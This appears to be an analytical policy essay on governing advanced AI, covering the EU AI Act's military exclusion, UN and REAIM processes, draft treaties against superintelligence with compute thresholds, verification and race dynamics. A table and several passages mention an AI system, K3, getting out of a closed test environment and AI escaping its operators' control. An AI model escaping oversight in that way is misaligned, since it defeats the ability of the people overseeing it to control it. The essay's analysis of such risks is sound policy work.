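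Even an advantage of a few months may be enough for someone who acts at once, and knowledge of a secret weakness can stay useful for years if nobody else finds it. This weakens the usual reply that such advantages don't last, even though Anthropic released a model of the same class after two months and open models follow some months later. The remedy of open weights spreads power more widely, but it also spreads hacking ability, which AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

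A ban on autonomous weapons would do more about this danger than about the other four. A leader who wants to seize power by force needs soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. An army of machines would remove that check. The ban would also help a little with loss of control, since an AI system that escaped its operators would have fewer weapons it could use without human help.

| Danger | Strongest evidence | Main doubt | What the two bans would change |
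|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | General models took over a hardened test network in every completed run | No human defenders, and some protections off | Very little |
| Help with biological weapons | Two models cooperated with requests in 2025 | Artificial tests that did not measure practical help | Nothing |
| Loss of human control | K3 got out of a closed test environment | A configuration flaw and no direct harm | Fewer weapons for such a system to use |
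| AI that speeds up AI research | Unusually fast progress before Mythos Preview | A larger model and better chips may explain it | Nothing |
| Concentration of power | Two companies and one government hold secret cryptographic findings | Rivals catch up within months | Leaders would still need human soldiers |

Even if every doubt about the last four dangers is justified, cyberattack alone is enough to defeat the claim that weapons rules make limits on general AI unnecessary. As Marcus puts it, AI "doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm", and cyberattack is already a danger, so a limit that began only at AGI or superintelligence would also miss it.

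## Separate rules for civilian and military AI: the EU AI Act and the United Nations

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that already covers several dangers weapons rules would miss. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks such as offensive hacking and help with biological weapons. But the Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, and the United Nations (UN) makes a similar division between civilian and military AI. When an army adopts a general-purpose model or trains its own, it is often unclear who is responsible for scrutinizing it.

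### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. That made sense for software with one purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model might have had no duties until a customer put the model to a high-risk use. The customer would then have been responsible for a model it had not trained and could hardly inspect.

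ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the Act, and drew attention to this gap. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct because they feared binding rules would hold back European developers. The compromise of December 2023 kept the rules on use and added rules for models. Most developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

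The Act presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about $1.2\times10^{25}$ operations, which puts it just over the line. With 10,000 chips that each manage $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the training would pass the threshold in 29 days.

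The main advantage of this number is that regulators can calculate it before anyone uses the model. But like any fixed compute limit, it becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model, and a developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size.

### Which duties apply now

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. The new dates in the table come from Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, and the other dates come from the Act as adopted in 2024.

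| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 (delayed) |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (delayed) |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (delayed) |

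The rules on general models therefore came into force before most of the rules on particular uses, although legislators had added them last. Rules on use apply to thousands of companies in many industries, while rules on frontier models apply to a handful of developers. The EU postponed the rules on use partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising general models, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

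This is some evidence against the idea that narrow rules must come first because they are easier. The evidence is limited because the Act's duties for AI models concern testing and reporting, and the Act does not limit how capable a model developers may build.

### What the military exclusion leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. It still covers a product sold to both civilians and soldiers, but not the army's own use of that product.

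| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A developer sells one model to European businesses and to an army | To the model, but not to the army's use of it |
| A contractor builds targeting software on that model, for armies only | Not to the targeting software |
| Police later use the same software to find suspects | Yes, to that use |
| A defence ministry trains a model for itself | Almost certainly not |

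In the first case, the army benefits from safety tests done for civilian customers. The benefit shrinks if the army changes the model or asks for a version with fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The duty to report serious incidents also works badly here, because a developer can hardly report incidents it cannot see.

The last case, in which a ministry trains a model for its own use, is more serious for anyone who wants limits on general AI. Such a model could be as capable as any on the market and as likely to escape its operators' control, yet the Act would not require the ministry to test it.

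The Act excludes military AI partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. Its preamble also describes public international law as the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. International humanitarian law applies to such weapons, but states have not yet agreed on binding rules specifically for them.

### The same split at the United Nations

Until 2024 the UN General Assembly had passed several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI but none on military AI, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. It now deals with both, but in separate bodies.

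In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 experts who serve for three years and produce one "non-prescriptive" report a year. Governments, companies and others discuss the report at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days and meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The topics include safe AI systems and human oversight, but both bodies must keep to "the non-military domain".

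Negotiators tightened that exclusion over successive drafts. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only described an earlier agreement as concerning non-military AI. The next draft specified that the resolution itself did not cover military development or use. That might still have left the panel free to choose its own subjects, but the draft of 17 July extended the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do. The Assembly kept this wording and adopted the resolution without a vote.

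The panel may be able to study more than the wording of its mandate suggests. It cannot study AI "for military purposes", but a model's ability to find flaws in software has a military purpose only if someone uses it for one. A report on what frontier models can do that doesn't mention military use should fall within the mandate, though a government that disliked the report could still object.

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee took up military AI, and in December 2025 the full Assembly adopted a resolution on it by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Unlike the Geneva talks, the resolution covers military AI as a whole, including decision-support systems such as Maven. However, it set up only an informal exchange of views.

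That exchange took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the ideas ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia opposed anything binding, and the United States did not attend. Most participants agreed that more talks would be useful. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that on 30 October, with 171 states in favour, the disarmament committee approved a third resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue".

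*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from GCSP, a Geneva security institute, describes an opportunity to bring the many military AI initiatives into one forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult. Such a forum would reduce duplication among disarmament diplomats, but it would not cover the training of frontier models.

### Who signs military declarations

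Outside the UN, governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 states endorsed the 2023 Hague document and more than 60 endorsed the 2024 Seoul document, according to RSIS (2026). The United States endorsed the Seoul document, but China did not. It also addressed how to prevent AI from helping terrorist groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*. Much of that danger comes from models sold to civilians, so governments already had difficulty limiting a military summit to military AI.

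The United States also launched a non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed its measures, which include legal reviews of new weapons, training for users, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the joint declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The declaration's 20 principles were undemanding. For example, they affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security".

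The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and Ukraine. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states among them, so the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea are missing.

The low number may have had little to do with AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are not on Spain's list. But Finland also borders Russia and signed, so this explanation is incomplete.

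### Which side the Manchester Compact falls on

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes the G20, a group of the largest economies, will adopt it as the "Manchester Compact" at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

The principle has no military exception, so if states applied it literally, it would cover a drone that picks its own targets as well as a model in a laboratory. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four narrower "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". None of the four mentions armed forces, and two are mainly duties for developers. As it stands, the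 Compact belongs on the civilian side and has a general target.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute told him that, although it was "highly uncertain", AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also warned that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Those techniques would be no more reliable in a defence laboratory, so a compact that excluded such laboratories would not cover part of the danger Burnham described.

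Including armies would be awkward even for Britain, which voted against the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Russia and the United States, which also belong to the G20, would probably resist more strongly. According to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain may have to leave armies out to keep a negotiation going, and even that may not win over the United States.

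### Is agreement easier without defence ministries?

The usual argument for separation is that states will accept rules on civilian AI sooner if those rules don't restrict their armed forces. In February 2026, sixteen days after the military AI summit in A Coruña, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at a civilian AI summit in New Delhi. But that declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

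Later in the year, the UN's economic committee voted on a Russian draft about non-military AI. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the draft called for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposed monopolies by a few companies and states. The United States and the European Union objected. The number of abstentions below comes from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while CNews gives 42.

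| Text | Subject | Support |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Civilian | Adopted without a vote |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Military | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Military | 45 states |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Civilian | 86 states |
| Russian draft, November 2026 | Civilian | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstaining |

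A proposal's content and sponsor seem to matter at least as much as whether it covers military AI. States split over the Russian draft even though it left out the military, while 167 states supported a resolution that included it. Leaving out military AI probably did help with the UN panel, since the United States and Russia would have had strong reasons to object to a panel that studied their weapons.

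Separating civilian from military rules does less to overcome American opposition to rules on AI in general. In the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI development, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews. The American objection covered more than weapons, so taking weapons off the agenda would not resolve it.

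The argument for joining the civilian and military tracks is that both use the same models and chips. People were using Claude for office work while it was reportedly also being used to help select targets in Iran. A scientific panel that cannot study military uses will not fully understand how such models fail under pressure. Disarmament diplomats may learn about a new capability only after armies have begun to use it.

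A single negotiation on everything would probably be worse, though. Any dispute about drones could then hold up rules on incident reports, and Russia could use its resistance in one area to extract concessions in another. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe AI as a many-sided issue that needs a many-sided response, which is a reasonable argument for several forums.

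The harm from a military exemption depends on how strict the rule is. The EU's law can still work with one because it requires developers to test and report, and civilian tests are useful even if armies do none. But an exemption could defeat a rule meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, such as those in some proposed treaties. Suppose a country has a data centre with 100,000 chips and declares a tenth of them military. If inspectors may not examine those 10,000 chips, the country can use them to train a model past the EU's threshold every month. Civilian and military training look alike from outside, so the inspectors would have to rely on the country's word about which chips were military.

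Governments could instead regulate training and military use separately. One set of rules would cover the training of very capable models, whoever the customer was, and disarmament bodies would continue to deal with how armies use them. This would close the largest gap without putting drones and incident reports into the same negotiation. But defence ministries would have to accept outside checks on their most advanced computing, which no major military power has offered to do.

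## Draft treaties to stop superintelligence

A ban on building superintelligence would have to cover defence laboratories, because a government could otherwise build it there. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty covering these laboratories, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wanted to show how the prohibition called for in the previous month's statement on superintelligence could work in practice. The researchers think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods might well wipe out humanity, and that even a 10% chance of this is too high. They admit that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

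### What the draft would prohibit

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the working rules apply to training compute and chips. Any unauthorised training run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. The draft counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

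| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Training with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
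| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large clusters |

These limits are low. Even the prohibited level is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, so the draft separately limits further training of them. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Officials could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the prohibited level.

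### How long a secret project would take

If $n$ chips each perform $r$ useful operations a second, a training run of $C$ operations takes

$$t=\frac{C}{nr}$$

With $r=4\times10^{14}$, about 40% of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 chips need about 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and five years to reach $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and get 7.3 days and two years. Either way, the owner of a small cluster could reach the monitored level without anyone noticing, but would need years to reach the prohibited one.

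A determined cheat would hide more than 16 chips. How much that matters depends on the limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in several proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above $10^{25}$ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would set the limit at $10^{27}$. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to reach each limit at $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second.

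| Hidden chips | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 of these chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner who deliberately conceals a site could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

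Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP much more easily than one of $10^{24}$, but the higher limit would allow models trained with a thousand times as much compute. Under the lower limit, a model secretly trained with slightly more than $10^{24}$ FLOP would be comparable to a leading model of 2024. This would not be a catastrophe, so inspectors could miss several such violations and still have time to catch a project large enough to be dangerous.

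That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. If efficiency kept growing threefold a year, in a little over six years a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would match what takes $10^{27}$ today. At the sixfold rate that some researchers estimate, this would take less than four years. A container of chips might then be enough for a project that now requires one of the largest data centres in the world.

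### Restricting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues want to stop algorithms from improving. Their draft treaty restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal. They call the restriction regrettable but think a compute limit would fail without it. One invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, as much as around two years of ordinary progress.

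To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The draft's commentary cites as a precedent a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it, even in a private company. Whether that law is compatible with free speech remains unsettled.

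The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring. A bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium, but someone with a better AI training method needs only chips, and fewer of them than before. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach to AI without drawing much attention.

The research rules also assume that people do the research. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, it seemed to Scher and colleagues that these were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of AI speeding up its own development were arguably visible, because coding agents had become so important in AI engineering. If they are right, monitors would have to check both whether chips were training a new model and what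 running models were working on. Scher and colleagues say the second check is much harder and might become impossible if governments wait too long.

### Inspectors and secrets

The United States and China would run the treaty through a two-member Executive Council, which other countries could join later. Each training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show the treaty's technical staff all its code and data. Developers could use only methods from an approved list, which would limit the harm from this disclosure by leaving rivals fewer valuable techniques to steal.

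The treaty would cover military data centres, but they could have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This might persuade defence ministries to accept the treaty, but it would also mean lighter checks where a government could most easily hide a project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might consider the arrangement unfair.

Host countries would also have to admit inspectors to undeclared sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each visit would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these visits, does not let an accused state block an inspection by itself. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have spies and satellites. But a full nuclear test ban was hard to agree on in 1963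 because countries could suspect a violation without being able to inspect the site.

More inspection would also give rivals more sensitive information. Daley considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would only declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Even then, a series of apparently harmless reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory ran experiments, how reliable a country's computing was, and how quickly it could mobilise in a crisis. A rival could also store the reports and learn more from them later with better AI.

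Daley describes the problem as self-reinforcing. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better analytical tools can make the problem worse, because they help the inspecting state both detect cheating and extract secrets from the same data.

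Daley wants monitoring systems that answer one question for inspectors, such as whether a run stayed below a limit, and let the inspected state check what else was collected. No one yet knows whether such a system could withstand a hostile intelligence service. It would also have to work fast, because a run on ten thousand hidden chips would pass the draft's prohibited level in three days, and the developers could copy the model before inspectors found out.

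### Is superintelligence easier to control than military AI?

Despite these difficulties, some researchers think a treaty on superintelligence would be easier to verify than one on military AI in general. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply Vaynman and Volpe's two measures, distinguishability and integration. Military AI does badly on both. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which are easier to tell apart from those used for most civilian AI. No army or economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet, so inspectors would learn less about a country's military or economy.

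Vaynman and Volpe themselves reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control and apply the same analysis to AGI. They expect AGI to come from commercial companies and to spread through the economy as electricity did, with no long gap between the leading countries. Katzke and Futerman instead envisage a distinct state project, more like the one that built the atomic bomb.

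So far, AI development looks more like what Vaynman and Volpe describe. A company that wants a better coding assistant and a company that wants superintelligence would do much the same work for years, in the same kind of data centre. The training runs that a treaty has to stop are already part of the economy, even though superintelligence may not be, so the draft's limits would prohibit useful products along with dangerous ones. Katzke and Futerman's argument about size is stronger, since a very large data centre is hard to hide whatever its purpose. They acknowledge that this advantage would weaken if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less compute.

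Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, draws another reason for doubt from history, comparing technologies that do physical damage with those that mainly process or carry information. States have made binding treaties about the former, including chemical and nuclear weapons. For computer networks they have produced only UN reports and voluntary measures, and for automation they have produced nothing. Dumbacher expects a similar outcome for AGI, because its harms are less tangible and governments will not want to give up an advantage. The pattern is real, but advanced AI depends on a few factories in a way those earlier technologies did not. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. A treaty could therefore rely on counting chips, even if software cannot be counted.

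### A race as a trust dilemma

Verification is useful only if states want restraint. Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, above all that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would be better off if neither built it.

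Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In each cell of the table, the first number is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The version that Katzke and Futerman print has the payoffs in the two mixed cells the other way round. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma, so the table here follows their text. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$, it gets $10p$ on average from holding back and $2p+(1-p)$ from racing. Holding back is better when

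$$10p>1+p,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{9}$$

A state would need only slight confidence that its rival will hold back, and imperfect inspections could provide that. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If a state that holds back alone could be dominated by its rival forever, a payoff of 0 looks too high. With a payoff of −10, the state needs to be 58% confident. If that payoff stays at 0 but racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, because leaders expect to win safely, the state needs to be 50% confident. If leaders think winning is better than mutual restraint, no amount of confidence is enough.

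Katzke and Futerman give another, much less encouraging example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, so it builds its own. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risk of war and the threat to democracy, which make racing less attractive in their game. The trust needed for a treaty therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe in those dangers.

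### When a leader expects to win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a more detailed model. Aguirre is a co-author, so the team has reason to hope that a moratorium is possible. In the model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how sure everyone is that superintelligence can be built.

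A simplified version shows why belief in the risk matters. Let a safe win be worth 1 and a mutual pause 0.5 to each side, and assume that a state which races against a paused rival always reaches superintelligence first. If its leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, racing is worth $0.85-0.15C$, where $C$ is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a win is. The state then prefers to pause if $C$ is above 2.3, and anything close to human extinction would easily exceed that. If its leaders put the risk at 1%, $C$ has to exceed 49.

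In the full model, the two sides are most tempted to race when they are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough to hold back. In another case, the leader would pause out of caution, but the weaker state would race because it sees a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", but that it is growing as more people take the danger seriously. Their evidence for this is mostly open letters, official actions and opinion polls, which may not reflect what leaders believe.

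Daley is more hopeful about rivals who are nearly level, since neither can count on keeping a lead and both would value a warning about the other's progress. The two views are compatible if the prospects for cooperation depend on how much the winner gains. Near-equals can risk exchanging information when winning brings only a temporary advantage. If winning brings lasting dominance, however, being nearly level makes each side more desperate to finish first, and a clear leader has no reason to help its rival monitor its progress. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and add that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

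### Sabotage, cartels and a peace treaty

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state which tries to dominate others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if that fails, by striking its data centres. They argue that no state would try if it expected this response. This approach requires no signatures or inspectors, and nuclear rivals have lived with mutual vulnerability for decades.

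Sabotage requires good intelligence, because a state has to recognise a dangerous project before it is finished. Without an agreed limit, one side might mistake a large commercial training run for a bid for supremacy. Sabotage can also destroy a laboratory's data centre but leave it with its algorithms. In an essay for RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller adds that an attacker who expects to stay anonymous is hard to deter, and that a leader's beliefs about AI can lead to war even if they are wrong. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that chose a disastrous war because the alternative seemed worse.

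The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues still relies on such threats. As a last resort, it would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but non-members would not. If a non-member had nuclear weapons, enforcing the treaty against it could cause the kind of war that Katzke and Futerman want to avoid. The treaty's advantage over pure deterrence is that everyone would know in advance what was prohibited, and members would try inspections and sanctions before using force.

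The RAND and Perry World House essays disagree about whether slowing down is desirable. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a fast and open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but competitors who are close to a decisive breakthrough have strong reasons to hide their progress.

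Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. The cartel could make weapons rules easier to verify, and it would not need Russia's consent in Geneva. But companies would still be free to build ever more capable general models, provided they labelled the military versions.

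Carayannis and Draper (2022) make a still broader proposal, a universal peace treaty that would outlaw war itself. They fear that a state would use a militarised superintelligence to seek global domination, or that the system would go to war on its own. The UN Charter already prohibits wars of aggression, but governments still start them. A peace treaty between states would also do little about a superintelligence that had escaped from a civilian laboratory.

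### Chip export controls: a limit on one side

American chip policy is the nearest thing to an existing limit on general AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly on the grounds that they could strengthen China's armed forces. But the restrictions also limit civilian AI, because they affect a company that makes office software as much as one that plans drone swarms.

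Chinese companies got round the controls partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. That suggests compute limits can slow a capable laboratory considerably but not stop it. In 2025, before this rule, Vaynman and Volpe thought export controls would not prevent rough parity between the United States and China.

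Export controls bind China without its agreement and place no limit on the United States, so they are not arms control in the usual sense. They leave American companies free to build superintelligence and therefore do nothing about the danger that one of them loses control of it. They may make a treaty easier by giving officials practice in tracking chips, but they also make it harder by encouraging smuggling, because smuggled chips are the least likely to appear on any register. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in under ten months.

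### What a limit on training would leave alone

A perfectly enforced compute limit would still permit most autonomous weapons. Software that finds vehicles in a drone's video can be tiny. The smallest versions of YOLO, a popular family of programs for recognising objects, need roughly 9 billion operations to process one image. Training takes about three times as many per image, because the program also has to adjust itself. With 120,000 images and 500 passes through them, the total is

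$$3\times(9\times10^{9})\times120{,}000\times500\approx1.6\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about 6,000 times less than the draft's monitored level and 600,000 times less than the prohibited one. A single H100 could in principle do it in just over an hour. A military version might need more images and several attempts, but it could use a hundred times as much compute without permission. The finished program can run on a small module like the one in Russia's Lancet drone. The draft also explicitly protects research on robots for specific tasks and on self-driving cars, much of which would help a maker of armed vehicles.

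Existing general-purpose models would remain too. An army could keep using a model like Claude to propose targets, and criminals could keep using downloaded models to break into computers. Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of hacking material takes about $6\times10^{20}$ FLOP, which would not need approval under the draft. A freeze would leave current models' abilities in place, but it would stop the next generation from being better at hacking, which matters a lot when abilities are growing so quickly.

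Nuclear launch systems would also be largely unaffected, since a warning system running very simple software can raise a false alarm, and the Soviet Perimeter system worked without modern AI. Katzke and Futerman accept such gaps and suggest separate agreements for military drones, automated cyberwarfare and systems that could design new biological weapons, because a treaty covering all AI would be unworkable.

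In the staged route that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty, the United States and China begin with narrow promises to rule out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and elections. Scher and colleagues present this step as building on the two countries' 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. In the next stage, the two governments tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate a ban only after that. Scher and colleagues call the route hypothetical and do not recommend it. The promises about use might create some goodwill, but exchanging information about chips and data centres would do much more to make the later treaty verifiable.
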